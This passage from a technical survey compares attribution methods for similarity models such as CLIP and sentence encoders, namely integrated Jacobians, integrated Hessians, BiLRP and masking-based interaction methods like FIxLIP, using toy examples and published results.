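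Baniecki and colleagues object that the method covers only cross-input pairs and omits main effects and within-input interactions. The objection is right about main effects, since the four-term difference removes them. But if a within-input interaction affects the match with the other input, as "not good" does here, its effect is still in the matrix, mixed inseparably into the cross-input cells.

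### Too few steps, and Interaction-CAM

Moeller and colleagues place their N points at α = 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. In the toy model, this gives:

| N | "good" with "bad" | "not" with "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Exact | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a single point, the cells sum to three times the score, and the cell for "good" is 1 when it should be 0. Interaction-CAM would also give that first row, because it multiplies the hidden states by the two Jacobians at the actual inputs. Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis proposed it in 2023, and Lerman and colleagues had arrived at it independently in 2021. Moeller and colleagues show that it is the special case of their method with N = 1 and a reference of all zeros. It is much faster than the full method, but its cells have no fixed total when the towers are nonlinear.

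Placing each point in the middle of its segment takes no extra computation and usually reduces the error faster. In the toy model, a single midpoint at α = 0.5 gives the exact answer because the gradients change at a constant rate.

Real towers are less regular, and S-MPNet needs far more steps at its early layers than at its late ones. The number of layers still to come can't be the whole explanation. Every layer of a shallower distilled RoBERTa model did converge with few steps, but a RoBERTa model as deep as S-MPNet also did better at its early layers than S-MPNet did. Möller and colleagues conclude that the error depends heavily on the model.

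The error in the total is easy to measure, but it is an incomplete check because errors in individual cells can cancel. Doubling N and comparing the cells is safer.

### Integrated Hessians

A few years before this work, Janizek and colleagues found another way to get pairs from integrated gradients. The integrated-gradients value of feature i is itself a differentiable function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time and ask how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features the result is

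Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫∫ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

with the derivative taken at r + αβ(x − r). They call the method integrated Hessians, after the table of second derivatives. All the cells, including the diagonal ones, add up to f(x) − f(r). A diagonal cell Γᵢᵢ is what remains of feature i's attribution after subtracting its interactions, and Janizek and colleagues read it as the main effect.

To apply integrated Hessians to a dual encoder, one would join the query and the document into one long input. The result would include cells for pairs within an input, which integrated Jacobians lack. But the two methods give different results even for the simplest match. Suppose f = a × b, with a = b = 1 and a reference of zero. Integrated Jacobians assign the whole score of 1 to the pair. In integrated Hessians, the mixed derivative is 1 and the average of αβ is 0.25, so Γₐᵦ and Γᵦₐ are 0.25 each,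 and the two diagonal cells also get 0.25 each. Half the score appears as main effects, although neither a nor b produces anything alone. This happens because the joined path moves both inputs at once. That seems a serious drawback for a score that is a product of two embeddings.

Janizek and colleagues also replace ReLU, a common activation function made of two straight pieces, with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, without retraining the network. They do this because a network built with ReLU has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere. Integrated Jacobians don't need this replacement, because the mixed derivative of a dual encoder is a product of first derivatives.

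The original tests of integrated Hessians used models with a single input. In one, the target was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten simulated features. The researchers removed the interactions that a method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast its error grew. The error grew faster with integrated Hessians than with three rival methods. This is decent evidence that integrated Hessians ranks interactions well, but it doesn't address the problem with products of embeddings.

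### Exact sums from a retrained encoder

Möller and colleagues wanted the cells to add up to the score, which requires all three reference terms to be zero. They used a sequence of padding tokens as the reference and subtracted its embedding from every embedding, which makes the reference embedding zero. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so they also replaced it with the dot product. Both changes alter the scores, so they fine-tuned each model for five epochs on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

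They measured the cost by the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distilRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa, no earlier sentence training | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

For the best model, S-MPNet, they describe the drop in correlation with human ratings from 87.6 to 85.9 as modest. Those figures are for the cosine, but the attributions add up to the dot product, which correlates at 82.6, five points below the standard model. Without normalisation, a sentence's score with itself also need not be 1.

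The retrained encoder is a different model from the original, which matters more than the few points of accuracy it loses. Someone who wants to know why a deployed search system ranked a passage first would get an explanation of a closely related model instead. Möller and colleagues name the need for retraining as their most important limitation. They later released cosine-based exact models that perform on par with standard ones, but these still don't explain the model that was originally deployed.

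Because the sums were exact, they could measure how many pairs a score depends on. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, they added up the cells in order of absolute size, starting with the largest. The top 5% of cells summed to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. In many sentence pairs, the largest cells add up to far more than the score, or to a negative number, and the small cells make up the difference. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 points required 78% of the cells, and bringing it below 2 points required 92%. The five strongest word pairs shown in a figure can therefore add up to something far from the score, even when each of the five values is accurate.

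Nouns and verbs were prominent among the largest cells in a pilot analysis. The matrices also differ between models, and two encoders that give the same sentences similar scores can divide those scores differently among feature pairs.

The 2023 paper says that its attributions are provably correct and faithfully explain what is important to the model. But the proof covers only the sum of the attributions. All three matrices for "not good" have the correct sum, so the proof can't show that one way of dividing the score among feature pairs is the right one. The CLIP paper is more careful and says that its attributions "should not be regarded as guaranteed robust and faithful explanations".

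### Unmodified models and sums that miss the score

In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), Möller, Nikolaev and Padó skip the retraining. They compute the same matrix for the original model and treat the reference terms as negligible, so the cells are no longer guaranteed to add up to the score. The approximate attributions often agreed with the exact ones at deeper layers. Shankar and colleagues, who also include Padó, rely on this result to ignore the reference terms in CLIP, but the comparison involved only sentence encoders, so it is weak support for doing so.

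The cells may not add up to the score for two reasons, which have different remedies. In the earlier example of the photograph and caption, the score is 0.30 and the four-term difference is 0.10. If the cells sum to 0.13, the gap of 0.03 between the cells and the four-term difference is numerical error, and using more steps will shrink it. The gap of 0.20 between the four-term difference and the score changes only with the reference.

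CLIP's vision transformers read the image embedding from a class token, an extra position that belongs to no patch, and the text encoder reads the caption embedding from the token that marks the end of the text. By the later layers, these positions may hold much of the information from the rest of the input. If a program drops them because they have no place in a heatmap, the visible cells can add up to much less than the total, however many integration steps it uses. This shortfall can look like numerical error.

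### What the attributions show about CLIP

Moeller and colleagues applied the method to CLIP models from OpenAI and to several open reimplementations, without modifying them. They mainly wanted to know whether a model trained only to match whole captions with whole pictures also links individual words to the right regions of the picture.

One test used photographs from COCO, a collection with captions and hand-drawn boxes around objects. Each photograph had at least two kinds of object that appeared exactly once. If a caption mentions a dog and a ball, there are four sums to compute, one for each combination of a word and a box. The attribution between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the attribution between a name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. The second figure rose to 70.1% after the model was fine-tuned on COCO.

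The second number makes the first more convincing. The other object's box usually gets a negative attribution, so the 97.1% can't be explained by nearly every region getting a positive one. This test could catch the error in the linear example, where two models have identical heatmaps but one matches "dog" to the ball. Still, about a third of the attributions to the wrong object were not negative. Moeller and colleagues often saw positive ones in scenes such as tennis courts, bathrooms and kitchens, where the same objects regularly appear together. The contrastive loss does little to train a model to distinguish a racket from a court if captions and photographs nearly always contain both.

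They also changed the captions. A hard negative caption replaces one object in a correct caption with another that would be plausible but isn't in the picture, as in "a man holding an umbrella" for a man holding a racket. Unlike a caption with masked words, the altered caption is ordinary text, so the model is not being tested on strange input. They wrote a small set of about 100 such pairs for COCO by hand and generated others from templates with a procedure called HNC. For each pair, they recorded whether the score fell, and whether the attribution between the replaced word and the original object's box fell too:

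| | Score fell | Attribution to the object's box fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, written by hand | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HNC, from templates | 89.1% | 74.1% |

On COCO, the attributions behave as expected. On HNC, the two figures differ by 15 points, so in at least 15% of the pairs the score fell although the attribution to the box did not. In those cases, the drop appears in other cells of the matrix. The new word may change the hidden states of the words around it, and therefore their cells, or the method may assign the effect to the wrong cells. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

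In an open model trained on the LAION dataset, links between words and image regions were much weaker for snowboards, mobile phones and baseball bats than for sheep, bears and elephants. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on COCO improved the links for most classes, even though it gave no information about where objects were. In one picture, the model had given the surfboard a negative attribution, but after fine-tuning it clearly picked out the surfboard. Moeller and colleagues conclude that even models trained on billions of images need suitable training data for certain objects before they link the word to the object.

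They then examined the worst cases, about 200 for each of three models, in which less than a fifth of the positive attribution fell inside the object's box. About half were scenes with objects that usually occur together. The rest were partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, attributions that extended past the edge of the box, and real misidentifications. The scenes with objects that usually occur together may not be attribution errors, because if the model uses snow to recognise a snowboard, a correct explanation should include the snow.

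### Can negative values be trusted?

Moeller and colleagues take the negative attributions as evidence that CLIP penalises mismatches, whereas Shankar and colleagues use the same method but discard the negative attributions.

Shankar and colleagues revisited a 1999 eye-tracking experiment by Altmann and Kamide. People looking at a scene turned to the cake when they heard "the boy will eat", before the word "cake", but not when they heard "the boy will move". Shankar and colleagues computed attributions for the 18 original pictures and both versions of each sentence. They could do this word by word because each token in CLIP's caption tower attends only to earlier ones. In all four CLIP models they analysed, the target object had a larger advantage in attribution over the other objects before it was named when the verb was one like "eat" rather than "move", and the difference was significant.

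That result depends on how they first transformed the matrix. They set negative attributions to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. With the raw values, none of the four models showed the effect. Shifting all values up so that the lowest became zero produced the effect in three models, and applying a softmax produced it in two. They excluded a fifth model because it assigned negative attribution to the target object as soon as the verb appeared, which they blamed on a fault in that model or in their pipeline. They preferred the zeroing step partly because it worked best on these same 18 pictures, so the size of the effect is probably somewhat overstated.

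They conclude that negative attributions are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task. This conflicts with the COCO result less than it seems to. The COCO test sums the attributions between a word and the whole box around an object named in the caption, then uses only the sign of that sum. It finds a tendency over many pictures. The eye-tracking study compares the sizes of attributions across objects, most of which the sentence has not mentioned yet. In its 18 pictures, a few large negative values can outweigh everything else. A sign that is right about two times in three is informative on average but unreliable for any single picture.

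For a single picture, it's better to hide the region with the negative attribution and see whether the score goes up. If it doesn't, the negative value may come from the blank baseline, the straight-line path or another word's effect in the same cell, so it would be rash to conclude that the model detected a mismatch there.

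## Attributing a score to feature pairs by relevance propagation

Relevance propagation works only at the actual input, whereas integrated Jacobians average each tower's gradients over many points between a reference and the input. Relevance propagation divides the score among the neurons in the top layer, then among those in each layer below, down to the words or pixels. BiLRP, the version for two inputs, produces the same kind of attribution matrix with far fewer backward passes. The values in the matrix depend on the rule the user chooses for dividing relevance at each layer.

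### The rule for one input

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 for image classifiers. Take a neuron k that multiplies the activation zⱼ of each neuron below it by a weight wⱼₖ and adds up the results. If k has relevance Rₖ, then neuron j receives this fraction of it:

s(j,k) = zⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢwᵢₖ.

For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above and divides the total in the same way. The fractions sum to one, so the total relevance is the same at every layer. This property, known in the LRP literature as conservation, amounts to completeness enforced one layer at a time.

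### From neurons to pairs of neurons

In BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues developed for Siamese models, relevance belongs to pairs of neurons, one from each tower. At the top, each pair of matching embedding coordinates starts with its product, and all other pairs start with zero. These values add up to the dot product. Relevance then moves down by the rule

R(j,j′) = Σ s(j,k) s′(j′,k′) R(k,k′),

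where the sum runs over all pairs (k,k′) in the layer above. Eberle and colleagues also change the weights inside the fractions from w to w + γ·max(w,0). A positive weight therefore grows by a factor of 1 + γ, while a negative weight stays as it is.

A layer with 100,000 neurons has ten billion pairs, so nobody could apply this rule directly to a large network. But each term multiplies one fraction from each tower, which means that the towers can be handled separately. For every embedding coordinate m, we run ordinary LRP once in each tower, starting from that coordinate's value. This gives a vector rₘ of relevances for the features of the first input and a vector r′ₘ for the second. The attribution matrix is

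Σₘ rₘ r′ₘᵀ,

a sum of outer products: cell (i,j) adds up, over all coordinates, the relevance of feature i times the relevance of feature j. Eberle and colleagues prove that the result is identical to that of the pair rule.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose both towers compute the embedding (ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ + x₂)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The input a = (1, 1) has the embedding (1, 2), and b = (2, 1) has the embedding (3, 3). The score is 3 + 6 = 9.

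With γ = 0, the first coordinate of a has contributions of 2 and −1, so its relevance vector is (2, −1). The corresponding vector for b is (4, −1), and the outer product of the two has rows (8, −2) and (−4, 1). For the second coordinate, the vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 1), and both rows of the outer product are (2, 1). Adding the two outer products gives the left half of the table below.

With γ = 0.5, the weight 2 becomes 3. The contributions to a's first coordinate become 3 and −1, which are scaled to 1.5 and −0.5 so that they sum to the coordinate's value of 1. The corresponding vector for b becomes (3.6, −0.6). The second coordinate has no negative weights, so its vectors don't change.

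| | b₁ (γ = 0) | b₂ (γ = 0) | b₁ (γ = 0.5) | b₂ (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | −1 | 7.4 | 0.1 |
| a₂ | −2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Both matrices sum to 9, but the row for a₂ sums to 0 on the left and 1.5 on the right. Setting a₂ to zero changes the embedding of a to (2, 1) and leaves the score at 9. Here γ = 0 is correct because both ReLUs are active, so the towers are linear at these inputs and the left matrix is the exact linear solution.

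### When the cells add up to the score

Eberle and colleagues prove conservation for ReLU networks with all biases at zero, a condition that few encoders in use meet. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its total. It doesn't come from any input feature, so it can't be attributed to any cell. Without biases, an all-zero input has an all-zero embedding, so the three reference terms in the four-term difference are zero.

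They also prove that with γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to a simpler method they call Hessian × Product, whose cells are

aᵢ bⱼ ∂²f/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ.

With γ at zero, relevance propagation in a zero-bias rectifier network multiplies each feature by its gradient in its own tower and combines the results from the two towers by outer products. Interaction-CAM applies the same formula to hidden states. Integrated Jacobians with a zero reference also give the same scores for feature pairs, because the gradient in such a network is constant along the line from zero to the input. The three methods differ only when γ is above zero or the network is of another kind.

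### Noisy gradients and what gamma changes

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) notes that the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth in the worst case. The gradient describes only the piece that contains the input. Suppose the output rises by 1 as one feature goes from 0 to 1, but in tiny zigzags with slopes of 11 and −9. The average slope is 1, but the gradient is either 11 or −9, and a minute change in the input can switch it from one to the other. Researchers call this effect gradient shattering.

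Inside the network, the noise comes from large contributions that nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 10 and −9, its activation is 1, and the plain rule splits one unit of relevance into 10 and −9. After three such layers, the absolute values can add up to as much as 19³ = 6,859, although the signed values still sum to 1. With γ = 0.5, the contributions count as 15 and −9, so the unit splits into 2.5 and −1.5, and the maximum after three layers is 4³ = 64.

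A larger γ also shrinks negative relevance, including any that reflects a real mismatch, so it can cause the kind of error in the worked example.

Theory doesn't determine how large γ should be. Eberle and colleagues derive their rules from deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each layer around a chosen root point, and γ sets the direction in which they search for that point. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) already describes the root point of a Taylor decomposition as a free variable. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the method reduces to gradient × input if the root points stay constant around the input, and that it can justify any explanation if they vary with the input. Their proofs concern models with one input, but BiLRP allows the same freedom in choosing root points.

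Sixt and Landgraf also recall an earlier finding that, under some LRP rules, randomising the last layer does not change the heatmap. Those rules multiply matrices with only positive entries, and the product soon spreads relevance in the same proportions whichever neuron it starts from. In BiLRP, each cell would then equal the similarity score times one share for its row and one for its column, so the matrix would not show which features matched. Eberle and colleagues lower γ from 0.5 in the early layers of their image network to 0 in the top ones, which should limit this problem.

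### The digit-matching test

To measure accuracy, Eberle and colleagues built a task for which the correct attribution is known. They trained a small network to reproduce a hand-written program's count of the matches between two random sequences of six digits. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding of 50 numbers, and its mean squared error fell to 0.001. A correct relevance matrix is nonzero only where the digits match.

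Cosine similarity measured how close each method's matrix was to the true one. Two crude baselines, one of which ignores the model, scored low. Hessian × Product scored much higher, but its matrix had spurious negative cells. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed most of these and scored highest. The best value of γ was small but above zero.

The test favours γ in one respect, because a count of matches has no negative cells and any method that shrinks negative values therefore gains accuracy. A contrastively trained encoder may well have real negative cells, and nobody can tune γ against a known answer in that case.

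### Corner flags, page borders and logos

Eberle and colleagues then examined VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, using the dot product of its activations at layer 31 as the score. To save time, they randomly projected these activations onto 100 dimensions. For a photograph of a horse and one of a sheep, the model matched the horse's muzzle to the sheep's head.

They also studied whether the model recognises a scene when things in it move. The average score for pairs of nearby video frames, divided by the average over all pairs of frames, rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31. This rise may overstate the model's tolerance of movement, because for a footballer taking a corner, BiLRP attributed a sizable part of the score to the corner flag, which doesn't move. For pairs of old astronomical illustrations that differed by a rotation, most of the score came from fixed elements at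 the centre and the border.

A matrix that points to the flag is only a hypothesis until someone removes the flag and computes the score again. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, carried out a test of this sort. For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed the similarity in CLIP to a text logo in the corner, and in two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, to the trucks. They trained truck classifiers on each model's embeddings and then pasted a logo onto every test image:

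| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy, as the explanations had suggested. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy with logos recovered to 85.0%. This is the best evidence that BiLRP can find a real fault. But it concerns scores between two images in convolutional networks, and it confirms a general reliance on logos, not the values of particular cells.

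### Astronomical tables

Eberle and colleagues also applied the method to the thousands of pages of astronomical tables in early modern textbooks, because historians want to know which books share tables. They trained a network to detect single digits, then added fixed layers that find neighbouring digits such as "25" and count each of the 100 possible pairs on a page. The similarity of two pages is the dot product of their counts.

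When BiLRP was applied to the digit model's score for two tables with identical content, it matched digits to digits, even where the same sequence appeared in different places on the two pages. When the score came from layer 17 of VGG-16, BiLRP did not single out the right digit pairs and assigned part of the relevance to the table borders. Eberle and colleagues argue that this one pair of tables was enough to establish which model was better. One pair can expose a fault such as reliance on borders, but it can't show that the digit model works on other pages.

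The follow-up paper, *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2023), relies on more than BiLRP. On annotated pages, the network's counts correlated with the true counts at 0.84 for sparse tables and 0.93 for dense ones. The group set γ to 0.5 for the digit network in 2020 but to 0 for a closely related network in 2023, so there is no standard value.

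### What transformers require

The plain LRP rule handles weighted sums. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers also need separate rules for normalisation and for products of two computed quantities, as in attention.

Attention multiplies a value h by a weight p that also depends on the input. Gradient × input assigns p·h to each of them, which doubles the relevance. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, and gradient × input adds up to zero.

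*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) treats the attention weights and the spread in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass, which changes the gradients but not the model's score. It passes relevance through GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in proportion to the activation. All other layers use the plain rule, without γ. BiLRP for transformers is therefore Hessian × Product with corrected gradients, and its test results are not evidence on whether γ helps.

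Because attention is held constant, if "not" works by changing how much another position attends to "good", the matrix does not attribute that effect to "not".

The corrections only partly restored conservation. On 300 sentence pairs in a Sentence-BERT model, the total relevance from Hessian × Product had no relation to the embedding values it should have matched. With BiLRP, the total rose with those values but did not equal them. The two became equal when Vasileiou and Eberle set the model's biases to zero, but this changes the model being explained.

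A run with 768 embedding coordinates needs 1,536 backward passes and took about two minutes on a 12 GB GPU. Integrated Jacobians with 50 points need 50 times as many passes.

### Noun matching and perturbation

Vasileiou and Eberle fine-tuned BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share. The correct matrix for this task has nonzero values only where the same noun appears in both sentences. The average cosine similarity to this matrix was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for dot products of the token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. The dot products matched all identical words, not only nouns. Hessian × Product gave more weight to nouns but also produced many negative values.

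The corrected rules clearly helped. However, the correct matrix again has no negative cells, and it describes what the researchers trained the model to do, which may differ from what the model learned. On new sentences, the model's counts had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts, so it may also have been using other words.

A second test used ordinary similarity models. Starting from a fully masked sentence, Vasileiou and Eberle restored its words from most to least relevant and measured how far the embedding was from that of the full sentence. A smaller area under this curve means that the method ranked the important words earlier. On the STS benchmark, the areas were:

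| Model | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| Sentence-BERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

Uncorrected gradients were hardly better than a random order, and for BERT they were worse. BiLRP was best in every row of the results, though only slightly for SGPT, a GPT-style encoder. But the test ranks single words by their row or column sums and measures one sentence's embedding, so it is evidence only about first-order attribution.

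### What the matrices suggest about text similarity

Vasileiou and Eberle summed the cells by part of speech over 1,379 sentence pairs. In Sentence-BERT, most of the positive relevance came from a few combinations, mainly nouns with nouns, nouns with verbs, and nouns with the separator token that ends each sentence. In a BERT model that averages its token vectors and was not trained for similarity, the pair of separator tokens contributed most. Separators carry no meaning of their own, which may partly explain why this model's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.47, compared with 0.85 for Sentence-BERT.

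On biomedical sentences, BERT and Sentence-BERT relied heavily on repeated or closely related words, such as "leukemia" appearing in both sentences. Both models overrated the similarity of pairs that experts had judged dissimilar, as one would expect from word matching. In multilingual BERT, matches between nouns and between verbs contributed less to the score when one sentence was English and the other German, and the scores also agreed less with human ratings.

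These are plausible accounts of known weaknesses. But Vasileiou and Eberle did not change the words in question to see whether the scores moved, unlike Kauffmann and colleagues, who did this with logos.

### Newer rules and the same product written two ways

AttnLRP, a set of rules from 2024, keeps the attention weights in the backward pass and splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Keeping the weights would let "not" receive credit for redirecting attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 × 3 first, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 × 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any factor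 to zero lowers the result by 24.

The problem also appeared in trained networks. The attributions of two image classifiers that computed the same function in a different order correlated at only 0.79. This weakens the reasoning behind the digit-matching test, in which Eberle and colleagues assumed that two models with the same outputs must have the same correct explanation, because LRP does not in general guarantee that such models get the same explanation.

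You et al. then compared the rules on BERT sentiment classifiers by removing one word at a time. On short film-review sentences, the effect of removal correlated at 0.52 with attributions that held attention constant, as Vasileiou and Eberle do, and at 0.22 with AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. The simpler rule, holding attention constant, therefore seems the safer default, although its correlation was moderate at best and the test used classifiers rather than dual encoders.

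Many transformers add a position vector to each word vector at the input. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that conservation fails if an explanation leaves out the relevance of the position vectors. In a dual encoder, a matrix that shows only the words' share would then not add up to the full score, and nothing in it would indicate where the missing relevance went.

*Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) uses LRP to explain matches between two photographs, and reports trouble keeping the values numerically stable on vision transformers, even with an existing implementation of LRP for transformers. Many CLIP models use a vision transformer to encode images, so LRP's success with convolutional networks may not carry over to them.

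*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a method that doesn't need new hand-written rules for each architecture's layer types. It follows the graph of elementary operations that automatic-differentiation software already records. It could be applied to a dual encoder by running it once per embedding coordinate in each tower. This would not settle how to divide relevance between the factors of a product. If DynamicLRP divides it equally, regrouping the multiplications in the code could still change the attribution matrix without changing any similarity score.

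## Estimating pair interactions by masking both inputs

Masking methods hide a random selection of words and patches, record the score, and repeat this many times. They then fit a simple formula to the recorded scores, whose coefficients are the explanation. They use only the model's inputs and scores, so regrouping the multiplications in the model's code doesn't affect them, though it can change the results of relevance propagation. They also work without gradients, for example on a model behind a web service. Because they mask the input itself, a row labelled "coffee" concerns the word "coffee" rather than a hidden state that attention has already mixed with other words. However, the model has to score thousands or millions of incomplete inputs.

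### InteractionLIME

Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, extended an older masking method, LIME, from one input to two. LIME fits a linear formula to a model's outputs on masked versions of one input. InteractionLIME fits a bilinear one. Let zᵢ be 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if not, and let tⱼ be the same for word j. Then

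score ≈ c + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ zᵢ tⱼ,

where Wᵢⱼ is the cell for patch i and word j. It counts only when both are visible. The fit gives more weight to masked pairs that are still close to the original, which it measures by averaging two cosines, one between the masked and original photographs and one between the masked and original captions.

This formula has no terms for main effects, which distorts the cells. In the earlier example with a blank photograph and an empty caption, the score was 0.14 with both inputs blank, 0.18 with only the caption, 0.16 with only the photograph and 0.30 with both. The cross-input interaction is 0.10. If we treat the whole photograph as one feature and the whole caption as another, the best fit of InteractionLIME's formula has c = 0.16, the average of the first three scores, and W = 0.14. The extra 0.04 in W comes from the main effects.

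Moeller and colleagues had to reimplement the method because the original code is not available. Their version replaces masked patches with the image's mean and masked words with padding. It masks each feature with probability 0.3 and fits W to 1,000 scores by gradient descent. They found that it was quite sensitive to its settings and needed extensive tuning to converge reliably. It ranked words well but patches poorly. They suspect this is because a caption has about 10 tokens and an image about 200 patches.

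With 196 patches and 10 tokens, W has 1,960 cells, so 1,000 scores are too few to determine it. Many matrices fit the scores equally well, and which one the fit produces depends on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. LIME usually masks larger image regions, but Moeller and colleagues masked single patches to compare it directly with their own method. The original method may therefore do better on images than their reimplementation did.

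### Shapley and Banzhaf values for three words

Game theory defines each feature's contribution more carefully. It treats the features as players on a team and the score as the team's payoff. We write v(M) for the score when only the features in the set M are visible. In the earlier toy model, which compares "not good" with "bad", v is −1 when only "good" and "bad" are visible, 1 when all three words are visible, and 0 for the other six sets.

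To get the Shapley value of a word, we reveal the words one at a time, note how much the score changes when that word appears, and average over all six orders. "Not" changes the score by 2 in the two orders where it comes last and by 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 4/6. "Good" changes the score by 1 in the two orders where it comes last, by −1 in the order "bad", "good", "not", and by 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1/6. "Bad" also has a Shapley value of 1/6.

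The Banzhaf value averages the change in score over sets of other visible words instead of over orders. Adding "not" changes the score by 2 for one of the four possible sets and by 0 for the other three, so its value is 1/2. For "good", the changes are 0, 0, −1 and 1, which average to 0.

| | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.17 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0.17 | 0 |
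| Sum | 1 | 0.5 |

Shapley values always sum to the difference between the full score and the fully masked score, a property called completeness that Banzhaf values generally lack.

For pairs, both approaches start from the four-score calculation used earlier, and its result depends on which other words are visible. For "good" and "bad", the result is −1 without "not" and 1 with it, an average of 0. For "not" and "bad", it is 0 without "good" and 2 with it, an average of 1. The average is also 1 for "not" and "good", with "bad" as the third word. The averages for the two cross-input pairs, 0 and 1, match the values from integrated Jacobians along a straight line.

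Shapley and Banzhaf interactions agree here because there is only one other word to show or mask. With more features, Shapley interactions give the same total weight to each number of visible features, while Banzhaf interactions give the same weight to each set of visible features. Almost all sets drawn from 70 features contain roughly half of them, so Banzhaf interactions mostly describe half-masked inputs.

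### FIxLIP and the choice of p

Seventy features have about 10²¹ subsets, too many to score. FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, samples some of them and fits the formula

v̂(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the visible features and the second over all pairs of visible features, including pairs within the caption or within the image. The coefficients minimise the expected squared error between v(M) and v̂(M) when each feature is visible with probability p, independently of the others. A set M of n features therefore has the weight

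p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|).

Baniecki and colleagues call this weighted error p-faithfulness. The pair coefficients that minimise it are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which average the four-score calculation over contexts where every other feature is visible with probability p. With p = 0.5, they are ordinary Banzhaf interactions.

The value of p can change the sign of a cell. In the toy model, the best-fitting coefficients are:

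| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Each single word | −0.18 | −0.5 | −0.98 |
| "good" with "bad" | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "not" with "bad" | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| "not" with "good" | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Predicted full score | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

With p = 0.3, "not" is usually absent, so "good" looks like a mismatch for "bad", but with p = 0.7, "not" is usually present and the same two words look like a match. Each value is correct for its own p, so a FIxLIP matrix is hard to interpret without knowing p.

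The single-word coefficients are all negative, although no word has any effect on its own. They compensate for the pair coefficients, which overshoot because they have to represent an effect of three words. A main effect in FIxLIP is therefore not necessarily what the feature contributes alone. In general, a joint effect of size m among k features adds p^(k−2) × m to every pair in the group. With p = 0.5, a three-way effect adds half its size to each of three pairs, and a four-way effect adds a quarter of its size to each of six.

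The last row of the table shows that the coefficients need not add up to the true score of the full input, which is 1. The full input has almost no influence on the fit. With 70 features and p = 0.7, nearly all sampled masks leave between 40 and 58 features visible, and the chance of drawing the complete photograph with the complete caption is about one in 70 billion. FIxLIP therefore explains how the model scores inputs with about 30% of their features missing. This can be informative about the complete pair only if the model treats masked and complete inputs similarly.

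Baniecki and colleagues compared p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A higher p was better at predicting which features mattered when less than half the input was missing, and a lower p was better when more was missing. Formulas fitted with p = 0.7 also predicted the scores of sparse inputs much better than formulas fitted with p = 0.3 predicted the scores of nearly complete inputs. This makes 0.7 the more sensible starting point for explaining a complete caption and photograph.

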